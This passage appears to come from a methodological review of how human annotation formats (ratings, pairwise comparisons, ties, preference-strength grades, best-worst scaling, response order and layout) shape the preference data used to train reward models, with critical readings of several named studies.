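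The ratings also depend on who gave them. The team assigned workers to single responses, so different raters could score the two responses in a pair. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that one person may use only the bottom of a scale and another only the top. If response A goes to strict raters and response B to lenient ones, B can get the higher score even if nobody preferred it. Averaging over three raters reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. On average, a fourth rater's score differed from the rounded average of the other three by 1.08 points, close to the 1.28-point average gap between the two responses in pairs where the formats picked opposite winners.

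The experiment needs a baseline for how often two groups of workers disagree when both use the same format. The closest available is the 62.7% agreement between one worker and the majority of three others on comparisons. Scoring agreement between the two formats by the same rule, which gives half a point when only one format has a tie, yields 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%. On this measure, changing both the format and the workers reduced agreement no more than changing the workers alone. Both figures are low, since guessing would score roughly 55%.

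The match makes the formats look a little more alike than they are. The 63.1% is agreement between two groups of three workers, whereas the 62.7% is agreement between a single worker and a group of three. Groups are steadier than individuals, so if the format made no difference, the first number should be clearly higher than the second. It is only 0.4 points higher, which hints at some format effect, though the experiment can't show how large. Even people repeating the same task don't agree with themselves much more often than the two formats agree with each other. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who repeated side-by-side comparisons after three days preferred the same response 68% of the time, while Bansal's two formats agreed 66% of the time when both picked a winner.

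Bansal and colleagues tested whether their result depended on which workers they sampled. They redrew the three workers four times, and the disagreement rate varied with a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. But each item had four workers, so any two draws of three shared at least two of them. The check shows that the result doesn't depend on any one worker per item. It doesn't address the larger problem, because every draw still compared raters from one group of 13 with comparers from the other.

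The most useful control in the paper is a third set of judgments, in which annotators saw both responses together and rated each from 1 to 7. The scale was the same as in the original ratings, so only the presence of the other response had changed. When the team converted both sets of ratings into preferences, the two sets disagreed on 58% of the 500 pairs, almost exactly as often as the original ratings and the comparisons had.

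Bansal and colleagues infer that people attend to different qualities when they see two responses together. That fits Hsee's experiments, which also kept the answer scale the same. But the control, like the main experiment, lacks a second round of separate ratings. Two such rounds, collected from different workers under identical conditions, might also disagree on more than half the pairs. The control does rule out the switch from numbers to choices as the whole explanation, since a similar amount of disagreement appears when people who see both responses still give numerical ratings.

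### The same annotators in one task

In Wang and colleagues' study, each annotator rated both responses before choosing one of six grades of preference, so the ratings and comparisons came from the same people. Three to five people judged each pair. The team turned the grades into numbers from −3 to 3 and averaged the three most similar ones. These averages had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness scores. The scores differed by three or four points in 93.4% of pairs with a strong preference, and by one point in 58.0% of pairs with a slight preference.

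A standard formula for normally distributed quantities can roughly convert a correlation into a reversal rate. Two measures with a correlation of 0.90 have opposite signs about 14% of the time. These disagreements occur mainly when both measures are close to zero, where rounding would often turn them into ties, so the rate of strict reversals should be well under 14%. Bansal's 34% rate of opposite winners corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48. The NVIDIA annotators were therefore far more consistent across formats than the two groups of crowdworkers.

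The design raises the correlation between ratings and choices, partly because the same annotator gives both within minutes. Someone who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 remembers those scores, and would contradict herself by choosing the second response. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites evidence that people's scores for different qualities, such as fluency and relevance, are less correlated when they give them in separate tasks. A similar carry-over from a rating to a choice seems likely.

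The annotators also saw both responses when they rated them, so the ratings and the comparisons were both joint judgments in Hsee's terms. The experiment tests whether changing the answer scale matters when people can see both options, but not the effect of seeing two responses instead of one, which mattered most in Hsee's studies.

The guidelines also linked the ratings to the comparisons. Annotators could choose "slightly better" only if the responses did equally well on correctness and on following instructions, and they had to choose "much better" if one response was correct and the other wasn't. Correctness was one of the qualities they had just scored, so the correlation partly measures how consistently they applied the same rules.

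Dropping outlying judgments and the most disputed 10% of pairs probably also raised the correlation. Finally, the responses seem to have come from models of different strength, whereas Bansal's all came from Alpaca-7B. Any two ways of judging agree better when the responses differ more in quality.

The comparison's lack of a tie option works in the opposite direction, because annotators who had rated two responses as equally helpful still had to pick one. Wang and colleagues report that annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. They take this as evidence that comparisons detect differences that a five-point scale misses.

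The 45.5% is less impressive than it sounds because averaging can make guesses look consistent. Suppose annotators see no difference and flip a coin between the two "slightly better" options, which count as −1 and 1. With three annotators, all three agree a quarter of the time, giving an average of −1 or 1; otherwise the average rounds to zero. With four annotators, at least three agree 62.5% of the time, and the procedure keeps those three. With five, at least three always agree, so every pair shows a "consistent preference". Guessing could therefore produce a figure above or below 45.5%, depending on how many pairs had three, four or five annotators.

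The guidelines told annotators to prefer the shorter answer when everything else was tied. Three people who follow that rule will all choose the shorter of two equally helpful responses, and their agreement will look like they noticed a small difference in quality. Some of the 45.5% must reflect real differences, since helpfulness scores are coarse and annotators often gave specific reasons for their choices, but it is impossible to tell how much from the figure alone.

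Another 7.4% of pairs had a difference in helpfulness but no overall preference. Wang and colleagues attribute this to annotators who disagreed, so that their choices averaged out to about zero. In such cases, averaging alone can create a mismatch between formats even if every annotator was consistent.

### The same experts, two days apart

A design between these extremes would have the same people do both tasks at different times. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, using Chinese paintings instead of model responses. Fifteen specialists, five for each of three kinds of painting, rated 150 works from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Throughout the rating phase, they could look at reference paintings for each score level, which were meant to help them use the scale in the same way. After two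 days' rest, they compared pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities and could call a tie.

The researchers converted each expert's ratings into preferences on the pairs she later compared, so that both formats gave the same kind of data. The experts agreed with each other more when comparing. Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two people, was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for the converted ratings. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when comparing and on 28.7% using the converted ratings. Comparisons had the higher kappa in 12 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

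These numbers measure how much the experts agreed with one another in each format, not how often an expert's comparisons contradicted her own ratings, so they can't be compared with Bansal's 34% reversal rate. They do show how much of the disagreement in rating data can come from the scale. Even with reference paintings, one expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. One expert gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. The crowdworkers in the Bansal experiment had no such references, and different workers could rate the two responses in a pair.

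The main weakness is that everyone rated first, so the experts had already studied both paintings by the time they compared them. Familiarity could have made their comparisons steadier, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The comparisons also took about 108 hours in total, compared with 7 for the ratings, although the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. Zhao and colleagues mistakenly describe Bansal's ratings and comparisons as coming "from the same annotators", which makes the 60% look like evidence of people contradicting themselves.

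The table summarises the three designs.

| | Bansal and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Responses from one model | Responses from models of different strength | Paintings |
| Same people in both formats | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both items in view while rating | No | Yes | No, but reference paintings were |
| Interval between formats | Does not apply | None, a single task | Two days |
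| Ties in comparisons | Allowed but discouraged | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Main result | Opposite winners in 34% of pairs where both formats picked one | Correlation of 0.90 | Higher agreement between experts when comparing |

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) isolates the effect of showing two translations together. Annotators marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two side by side, or only ranked two. As with the paintings, annotators agreed with one another more under both side-by-side methods than when judging one at a time. Marking errors side by side also made them more consistent about which errors they marked. Ranking was efficient but produced more ties, so it distinguished less well between translations of similar quality.

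None of these experiments repeats the Bansal design on model responses with the missing control. Such an experiment would have the same people judge each pair in both formats, on separate days and in random order, and have some of them judge it twice in the same format. Researchers could then compare how often judgments reverse between formats with how often they reverse within one format.

### The qualities each format rewarded

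According to the abstract of Bansal's paper, annotators rated denser responses higher but preferred accuracy when comparing responses. The worked examples don't fit this description. To find out why the formats disagreed, the team had new groups of workers judge 50 pairs and explain their answers, with three workers for each rating or comparison. As before, different people did the ratings and the comparisons.

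In one pair, the instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling" and mentioning each person only once. Neither response met these requirements. The first asked which of two people was better at peeling oranges. The second told a short story about someone who refuses to share an orange and then gives in, and it ended by giving away the answer. Two of the three comparers chose the story, and one of them called the other response "kind of boring in comparison". The raters gave the first response 4, 4 and 5, and the story 2, 1 and 2, listing the rules it had broken. The comparers favoured the denser response and the raters marked it down, the reverse of the abstract's summary.

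This example fits what Hsee's work predicts, since a broken rule is easy to spot in a single response, while dullness is easier to see next to something livelier. When both responses had broken rules, the comparers may have set that aside as a shared flaw and decided on their other differences. One comparer noticed that neither response contained a blank, and chose the first because the second gave away its own answer.

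Another reversal from the same set looks more like a close call than a difference in values. Both responses asked how often a historical counter-attack took place, and both were decent. The comparers preferred the first by two votes to one. The raters gave the first 6, 7 and 5 (an average of 6) and the second 7, 6 and 7 (an average of 6.67). One comparer changing her vote would have removed the reversal. The evidence suggests that close calls were common across the full experiment, since the four comparison votes were more evenly split on pairs where the formats disagreed than on pairs where they agreed.

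Bansal and colleagues think these close ratings leave room for the question format to affect the choice, since people who see little difference overall can let one quality decide. Random error would produce the same pattern, because small errors can change which response wins a close pair. When one response answered a factual question correctly and the other got it wrong, both groups identified the correct one and the ratings were far apart.

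The larger data also show no sign that either format rewarded length. In the comparisons, the preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words, with almost the same number of distinct words. Responses that scored 7 averaged 48.3 words, and those that scored 3 averaged 49.7. The orange story, where a fuller response won the comparison but lost on ratings, therefore doesn't represent the average pair. The team had capped the responses at a short length, so this isn't strong evidence about how annotators would treat a paragraph and a full page.

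Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the written reasons NVIDIA annotators gave for their comparisons. The model found that 77.5% discussed helpfulness, 61.4% correctness, 30.3% coherence and 23.6% length or brevity. Only 5.9% mentioned style, such as whether a response was friendly or funny. The guidelines told annotators to put instruction following and correctness first, so their reasons partly repeat the guidelines. There is no equivalent set of reasons for the ratings, so the classification can't show whether ratings and comparisons rewarded different things.

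Zhao's experts judged each quality separately in both formats. Comparing paintings improved agreement most for overall quality and artistic conception, and least for colour. An expert can assess colour in a single painting against a written standard, but conception is harder to judge without another painting to compare it with. The same may be true of whether an explanation is clear or a poem is charming.

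## Ties, preference strength and rankings of several responses

A developer who collects comparisons still has to decide whether annotators can call two responses equal, whether they should say how much better the winner is, and how many responses they see at once. Each decision changes the training data, and some can change which response the reward model scores higher.

### Ties and forced choice

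Wang and colleagues gave NVIDIA's annotators no tie option so that they had to state a preference. Annotators often use a tie option when they have one. Bansal's workers called 31% of pairs equal, even though the button discouraged it.

NVIDIA's form made annotators pick one response in every pair, but their grades still averaged zero on 22% of pairs, which the team dropped. Some annotators wrote in their explanations that the two responses were equal. So some of the disagreement between annotators was probably indifference that a tie button would have recorded.

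A forced choice is still useful if people who feel indifferent lean slightly towards the better response, because a tie would throw that information away. It is less useful if they guess. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what guessing does to the scores. They used a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that Rao and Kupper published in 1967:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + θ exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

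The parameter θ is at least 1 and sets how readily people call a tie. Swapping the two scores gives the probability of B over A, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. At θ = 1 there are no ties, and the model is ordinary Bradley-Terry. At θ = 2, two equally good responses tie a third of the time.

Suppose θ is 2 and A is truly one point better than B. Annotators with a tie option pick A 57.6% of the time, pick B 15.5% and call a tie 26.9%. The table shows what a model trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would learn from these opinions for each way of handling the ties. The first row uses the result Liu and colleagues derived, and the others follow from the same formula.

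| What happens to the ties | A's share of recorded wins | Gap the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators must choose, and guess | 71.0% | 0.90 |
| Annotators must choose, and a tie-break rule favours A | 84.5% | 1.69 |
| Annotators must choose, and a tie-break rule favours B | 57.6% | 0.31 |
| Annotators may call a tie, and the developer drops the tied pairs | 78.8% | 1.31 |

Liu and colleagues proved that guessing always shrinks the gap and never reverses it. The gap shrinks by at most log((1 + θ²) / 2θ). At θ = 2, this limit is 0.22, and small gaps shrink by about 11%. If equally good responses tie half the time, small gaps shrink by 25%. A smaller gap gives the reward less weight against the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

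A consistent tie-break moves the gap by log θ, or 0.69 in this example, towards the response that the rule favours, so a response that is truly half a point worse would get the higher score if the rule favoured it. NVIDIA's preference for the shorter of two tied answers is one such rule. A developer may well want short answers, but the size of the shift depends on how often annotators see no difference, which the developer didn't choose. Without a written rule, annotators may fall back on a habit, such as picking whichever response they read first.

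Nobody knows how often annotators guess. Liu and colleagues assumed that they always do when they see a tie, but had no human data with ties to test this. As evidence that ties are common, they cite ten reward models that other researchers trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons. The models gave many pairs almost equal scores. In one such pair, a user wants to buy a suit, and one response asks about the price range while the other asks for measurements. A tie seems natural there. But almost equal scores can also mean that annotators have firm preferences and disagree with each other.

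The team also had language models label ties in an existing dataset, and found that training with the tie formula worked better than ordinary training. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts the Rao-Kupper formula and the alternative Davidson formula to a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Neither formula helps if the annotation form has no tie button, unless the developer guesses θ.

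### Strength of preference

A strength scale records how strongly annotators prefer one response to another. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss does not use this information. NVIDIA counted "slightly better" as 1, "better" as 2 and "much better" as 3.

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of training on these grades. Write m for the strength, d for the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and σ(d) for the Bradley-Terry probability at that gap. The losses are:

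- Regular: −log σ(d)
- Margin: −log σ(d − m)
- Scaled: −m log σ(d)

The regular loss does not use the grade. The margin loss, which Meta's Llama 2 team introduced, subtracts the grade from the gap between the two responses' scores, so a "much better" response must score three points higher to bring the loss down to what the regular loss would be at a gap of zero. The scaled loss, which NVIDIA proposed, has the same effect as training the reward model on a "much better" pair three times.

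| Annotators' grade and current gap | Regular loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better", gap of 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| "Much better", gap of 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| "Much better", gap of 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |

Using the grades can change which response scores higher. Suppose a reward model learns one score for short answers and one for detailed answers to the same kind of question. Annotators find the short answer slightly better in 60% of the pairs and the detailed one much better in the other 40%. The short answer scores higher by 0.41 under the regular loss and by 0.40 under the margin loss. The scaled loss counts each vote for the detailed answer three times, so the detailed answer scores higher by 0.69.

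It isn't obvious which result is right. A strong preference held by a minority may deserve to outweigh a weak one held by the majority, for example when the short answer leaves out a safety warning. But the scaled loss assumes that "much better" counts exactly three times as much as "slightly better", a ratio the developers chose. Annotators may also use these labels differently, so one who readily picks "much better" would have more influence than a cautious one.

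A reward model trained on NVIDIA's data with the scaled loss scored 92.7 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. Models trained with the regular and margin losses both scored 91.5. A model trained by regression on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and training it further on the comparisons with the scaled loss raised its score to 93.7. Wang and colleagues concluded that the data format doesn't matter too much, as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded.

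These differences are small, and some could be due to luck, because the team tried three learning rates and several saved versions of the model for each loss and reported the one with the best RewardBench score. The advantage also nearly vanished when they trained a language model directly on the comparisons. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts with an LLM judge, the regular version scored 52.8 and the scaled version scored 52.9, each with a margin of error of almost three points. The same people also gave the ratings and comparisons in one sitting, which makes them more likely to agree.

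### Speed and satisfaction when judging several responses

Showing annotators more than two responses could make them faster or happier with the task, make their judgments more repeatable, or change which response they rank highest. Faster annotation doesn't imply more repeatable judgments or a different top response, but studies of these formats often measure speed and then recommend a format for general use.

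*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, written in 2022 and published in 2026) reports the largest experiment, with 360 online participants. Half worked on summaries of news articles and half on the colours of photos. Each participant used one of six interfaces, with 30 people per interface in each task. In every round, the participant judged one or more versions. An optimiser, a program that searches for better settings, then used the judgments to adjust settings such as the summary's length and propose new versions. The first four rounds were exploratory. After that, participants could stop when they were satisfied, up to a limit of 20 rounds.

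Participants rated one version on a slider, chose between two with a tie option, rated several on separate sliders, ranked several without ties, ranked several with ties allowed, or placed several on labelled levels from "Terrible" to "Excellent". The last format, the hybrid, records both the order of the versions and the distance between them. Every interface had an "I don't know" option. Ou and colleagues expected comparing two versions to work better than rating one, and longer lists to work better than pairs. They expected ranking to work better than rating, optional ties better than forced ranking, and the hybrid better than everything else.

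Participants who rated one version at a time did worst. They needed more rounds than those who compared pairs (effect size 0.21 for summaries and 0.20 for photos, where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum) and spent more time per version (0.31 and 0.65). Ranking lists didn't bring the expected further gain. Participants who ranked several summaries took longer per round than those who compared two, but about the same time per summary, and they didn't finish in fewer rounds.

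The comparison between single ratings and pairs doesn't isolate the effect of question format, because no single optimiser could handle all six kinds of answer. People who rated and people who compared therefore received suggestions from different programs. The program for comparisons also kept the best version so far among the options, so from the fifth round on, a participant comparing two summaries had often read one of them already. This may explain why judging two took no longer than rating one. Annotators who compare two new responses to a prompt don't have that advantage.

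The two plain ranking interfaces provide a better test because they used the same optimiser and differed only in whether they allowed ties. In the summary task, a typical participant ticked "I don't know" about 1.1 times per article when ties weren't allowed and about 0.2 times when they were. Decision time, number of rounds and satisfaction didn't differ significantly. So when a format forbids ties but offers "I don't know", participants use that option for some of the ties. Ou and colleagues discarded both ties and "I don't know" answers before optimising, so neither influenced the next suggestions.

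Participants called versions equal most often in the hybrid interface. Ou and colleagues recommend this interface partly because it gave higher "utility", meaning either the participant's own score or the value the optimiser inferred from the rankings. The photo results support this claim. For summaries, Ou and colleagues write that the hybrid beat both other ranking interfaces on inferred utility, but their table shows no significant difference. Higher utility also isn't the same as a better summary. Summaries got shorter over the rounds, as participants had asked, but their overlap with a human-written summary didn't improve.

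The satisfaction results are even less clear, because the paper's text and statistical table disagree. The text reports an average satisfaction of 73.67 out of 100 for people who ranked summaries with ties allowed and 63.75 for people who compared pairs. The table implies the reverse, with about 59 for ranking and 69 for pairs. Until someone reanalyses the public data, the study can't show which format people prefer.

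In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested another way to collect many judgments at once. Users watched short videos of a simulated robot, sorted them into two groups and said which group was closer to the behaviour they wanted. The system turned each answer into several pairs, using every video at least once. Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes with this interface and 21 minutes with ordinary pairwise comparison, in varying order. They produced 86.7% more preferences with the group interface but found it harder to use, and one called pairwise comparison "less cognitively demanding".

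The robots that trained on group judgments also earned a higher average reward, 1,043 against 648, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. In simulations where Kompatscher and colleagues allowed every method the same number of preferences, group comparisons chosen by an algorithm did significantly worse than pairs. Simulated users who picked their own groups did slightly better than pairs, though not significantly, and they picked groups using the robot's true reward, which real users don't know. The advantage of group comparisons seems to come mainly from collecting more preferences, and perhaps from choosing good ones.

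The display that Kompatscher and colleagues used may not carry over to text. A viewer can take in several clips of a falling robot in seconds, but has to read several answers to a medical question one after another. They say that their display might not scale to language models, and recommend no more than about 200 behaviours per round.

### Reliability

Best-worst scaling is a shortcut for ranking in which annotators see several items, usually four, and name only the best and the worst. Suppose an annotator sees the four answers about the capital of France from the first section and names B, the detailed correct answer, as best and D, "Lyon", as worst. Those two choices determine the order of five of the six pairs, all except A and C. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains this with a similar example.

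*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Crowdworkers either rated how positive or negative each term was, or picked the most positive and most negative of four terms. A term's best-worst score was the percentage of times people picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative. Each method used the same total number of answers, equivalent to 20 per term.

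To measure reliability, Kiritchenko and Mohammad split each set of answers randomly in half, used each half to score the terms and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was much larger for phrases that are harder to judge. For phrases with a negating word, the correlation was 0.91 for best-worst scaling and 0.78 for ratings. For the positive phrases among these, such as "nothing wrong", it was 0.79 and 0.17. Individual workers also gave a different rating 37% of the time when they saw a term again. The experiment has no matching figure for best-worst answers.

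Best-worst scaling matched the reliability of ten ratings per term with only three answers per term. But each best-worst question requires the annotator to read four terms, so each term is read 12 times, compared with 10 for the ratings. Reading takes almost no time when the items are single words, so the method probably does save work there. With responses of several hundred words, annotators spend most of their time reading, and the method might not save any work. Kiritchenko and Mohammad didn't measure how long either task took or how tiring it was.

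Kompatscher and colleagues could measure something closer to accuracy, because the simulator calculates the robot's true reward. Participants were told that the robot's centre should move to the right and that, if two robots were roughly equal, the one with the higher centre was better. By that standard, 10.8% of the preferences from group comparisons were wrong, compared with 12.8% from pairs. They suggest that misjudging a single video matters less when the user is comparing whole groups. With ten participants and no reported significance test for the error rates, the two-point difference is only suggestive. It is also weak evidence about cases where people have different tastes and no rule decides who is right.

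### Which response wins

None of these experiments shows whether judging several model responses at once changes which one ranks first. Ou and colleagues couldn't measure this, because each participant used only one interface and the versions depended on that person's earlier answers. Kompatscher and colleagues measured errors against a fixed rule and the quality of the trained robot, but didn't test whether the two interfaces favoured different behaviours.

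Kiritchenko and Mohammad scored the same terms with both best-worst scaling and ratings, so their data offer the closest comparison. The two orderings of all 3,207 terms had a correlation of 0.93, and a term's rank differed by 264 places on average. With only five answers per term, a more typical number, the correlation fell to 0.87 and the average difference rose to 363 places.

Some of that difference is random error. Judging by the split-half figures, random error alone would lower the correlation between the methods to about 0.98 for all terms and 0.91 for phrases with a negating word. The observed correlations were 0.93 and 0.74, so the two formats seem to order some items differently even after averaging 20 answers per term.

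For the 83 positive phrases with a negating word, the correlation between the methods was −0.05, although it could have been about 0.5 even with random error. Such phrases are hard to place. "Nothing wrong", for example, is mild praise made of two negative words. A rater has to decide how far above neutral it is, while someone choosing among four terms only has to decide whether another one is more positive. Kiritchenko and Mohammad suggest that the formats' results differ more as items become more complex. A page of advice is far more complex than a two-word phrase, but judging its quality is also a different kind of task, so the effect on judgments of model responses could be larger or smaller.

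## Response order, sequence and anchors

Two teams can collect pairwise comparisons of the same responses with the same buttons and still record different preferences. Three effects can cause this, and each needs its own control. A position effect depends on where a response appears within its pair. A sequence effect depends on what the annotator judged earlier, so it may differ between the third pair of the day and the fiftieth. Anchoring comes from a number, label or example that the annotator saw before deciding, such as a score or a suggested answer.

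### Which response comes first

Annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 comparisons preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, with no overall preference in the rest. Over 9,125 tasks, Response 2 won about 465 more times than Response 1. If neither position had an advantage, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 170.

Wang and colleagues suggest two causes. Stronger models may have written Response 2 more often, or annotators may have favoured the response they read last. Most of the gap (3.7 of the 5.1 points) comes from pairs graded "slightly better". The form had no tie option, so this fits the idea that annotators who saw little difference tended to choose the second response. But a slightly stronger model in second place could also produce this pattern.

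Annotators gave Response 2 the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%, almost the same gap as in their choices. These scores don't establish that Response 2 was better, because annotators gave them in the same sitting as the choices, and a habit of favouring the second response would affect both.

To separate the two causes, researchers have to vary the order. The Bradley-Terry formula can include a position effect as an extra term b, the advantage of coming second:

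P(second over first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₂ − r₁ + b)))

If every pair had the same quality gap, the HelpSteer2 result would mean that r₂ − r₁ + b is about 0.13. Response 2 could be 0.13 points better with no position effect, or the two could be equally good with a position effect of 0.13. Response 2 could also be worse, with a larger position effect offsetting the difference. Collecting ten times as many judgments in the same order would give a more precise estimate of the sum, but it would not separate the quality gap from the position effect.

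Swapping the order of two responses reverses the sign of the quality gap but doesn't change b, the advantage of being shown second. Suppose 60% of annotators choose response A when it comes second and 50% choose it when it comes first. In log-odds, A's lead plus b is then 0.41 and A's lead minus b is zero, so both are about 0.20. A developer who always showed A second would measure twice its actual lead, and one who always showed it first would measure no lead.

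Randomising the order of responses puts the better one second about half the time. Across many pairs the quality gaps cancel out on average, so any remaining preference for one position is a position effect. Showing each pair in both orders cancels the gap within the pair and so needs fewer pairs, but it needs two judgments of each, and an annotator who gives both may remember her first answer. Adjusting afterwards for each model's average strength is weaker, because it only works if the same models appear in both positions.

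In HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's larger dataset, the average preference is close to zero because opposite tilts in different kinds of pairs cancel out. On the scale from −3 to 3, where positive numbers favour Response 2, the average over 40,476 pairs was −0.003, compared with 0.065 in HelpSteer2, and Wang and colleagues describe HelpSteer3's position bias as low. Code pairs averaged −0.128, towards Response 1, while general, scientific and multilingual pairs averaged between 0.023 and 0.042, towards Response 2.

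With 8,857 code pairs, chance would rarely move the average by more than 0.04, so the code tilt is real. It is about twice as large as the tilt in HelpSteer2 and goes the other way. A general habit of favouring the last response wouldn't explain this unless programmers reading code behave differently from other annotators. Uneven placement of the 17 models that wrote the responses could explain it. Wang and colleagues again name both causes but can't separate them.

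In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) designed a swap test for LLM judges, then ran a matching test on people using 750 pairs of model responses to 25 instructions. They showed each pair in both orders and counted how often the judge picked the first response both times, and how often the second. Random guessing would produce each result 25% of the time. People picked the same position twice in 20% of pairs.

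That figure is below the guessing rate, but it doesn't rule out a position effect, because people with real preferences repeat a position less often than guessers do, whether or not they are biased. The size of the effect is how much more often a response wins when it comes first, which equals the share of "first both times" minus the share of "second both times." For Vicuna, a small language model, those shares were 32% and 17%, a 15-point advantage for coming first. Koo and colleagues, who compared people with Vicuna, give only the larger share for people, so the human effect could be anything from zero to 20 points in either direction.

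Public voting sites produce far more human comparisons and usually randomise the order. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 programmers, who saw two code suggestions in their editor, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepted the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one. The top suggestion was therefore both first to read and slightly easier to accept, so even an accurate estimate of its advantage would combine the two effects. The team showed the suggestions only when both were ready, so that a faster model couldn't gain by appearing earlier.

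Chi and colleagues recorded which model was on top in each vote. Because they also randomised the order, they could have estimated the position effect b, but the leaderboard formula they describe leaves it out. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), where people play two computer-generated games and vote for the better one, also randomises the order and fits one strength per competitor with no position term. Randomising is enough to stop position from favouring any competitor in a ranking, but the bias remains in the individual votes and may still matter after averaging.

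If the whole HelpSteer2 gap came from annotators, a response would win 5.1 points more often in second place than in first. The Gallup telephone polls found an average gain of 2.2 points for the option that came last, so an effect of this size is plausible. But the direction is unexpected, because survey theory predicts that people who read the options, as annotators do, favour the first. The bias could also be larger than 5.1 points, since stronger models in first place could have masked part of it. LLM judges can have a much larger position bias. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict went to the first response on 21 of 29 questions.

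### Earlier questions and earlier items

The largest experiments on sequence come from a different task, in which annotators decide whether a tweet is hateful or offensive. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 Americans from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, to one of five screen layouts. All five groups labelled the same 3,000 tweets using the same definitions and examples, with three annotators per tweet in each group. Because assignment was random, differences in the overall rates can be attributed to the layout, which wasn't possible in the Bansal experiment.

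| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

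The share of tweets labeled hateful varied by up to 6.7 percentage points across question layouts, and the share labeled offensive varied by up to 7.4. Both shares were lowest when the two questions appeared on the same screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that this is the most common layout in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. Annotators also tended to give a label less often when its question came second. When they went through all the tweets once for each question, they labeled 59.0% offensive if they answered that question first and 54.4% if they answered it second.

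*Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment by the same group, in which 1,007 people from Prolific labelled 20 tweets. According to Kern and colleagues, annotators called 46.6% of the tweets hateful when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The direction is the same as in the later study, but the effect is much larger than the 1.4 and 1.7 points found there. The effect of the one-screen layout did not replicate. That layout produced the highest share of offensive labels in the first study (40.0%, compared with 35.4% and 33.8%) and the lowest in the second, so the first study could not have been used to correct the labels in the second.

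Kern and colleagues also compared each tweet's majority label across layouts. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance, ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech and from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language. Like Bansal's 60%, these figures lack a baseline from two groups using the same layout. The shifts in the overall rates are still good evidence of a layout effect, but the disagreement about individual tweets may mostly reflect differences between the annotators.

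The team then trained classifiers on each set of labels. On a test set that combined all five layouts, those trained on the one-screen labels were the worst at detecting offensive language, with a balanced accuracy of 77.2% against 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. Classifiers did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from another, so it is unlikely that they learned a different standard of offensiveness from each layout.

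Each annotator had labelled a batch of 50 tweets, so the data could also show whether judgments change during a session. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, reanalysed 44,550 of the labels from 908 of the annotators. In a straight-line fit, the share of "yes" labels fell with each tweet by 0.057 percentage points for hate speech and 0.090 for offensive language. Between the first tweet and the fiftieth, that is a drop of about 2.8 points for hate speech and 4.5 for offensive language. The tweets were in random order, so the later ones shouldn't have been milder.

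The evidence for the declines is weaker than the published significance levels suggest. The standard errors match a calculation that treats all 44,550 labels as independent. But all 15 annotators of a batch saw its tweets in the same order, so if a batch happened to begin with its nastiest tweets, each annotator's labels would count as separate evidence of a decline. If all 15 always agreed, the correct standard errors would be almost four times larger and neither decline would be statistically significant. Annotators often disagreed, so the correct standard errors lie between these two extremes. Beck and colleagues mention failed randomisation as a possible cause. They found a significant decline in five of the ten combinations of layout and label, with no clear pattern.

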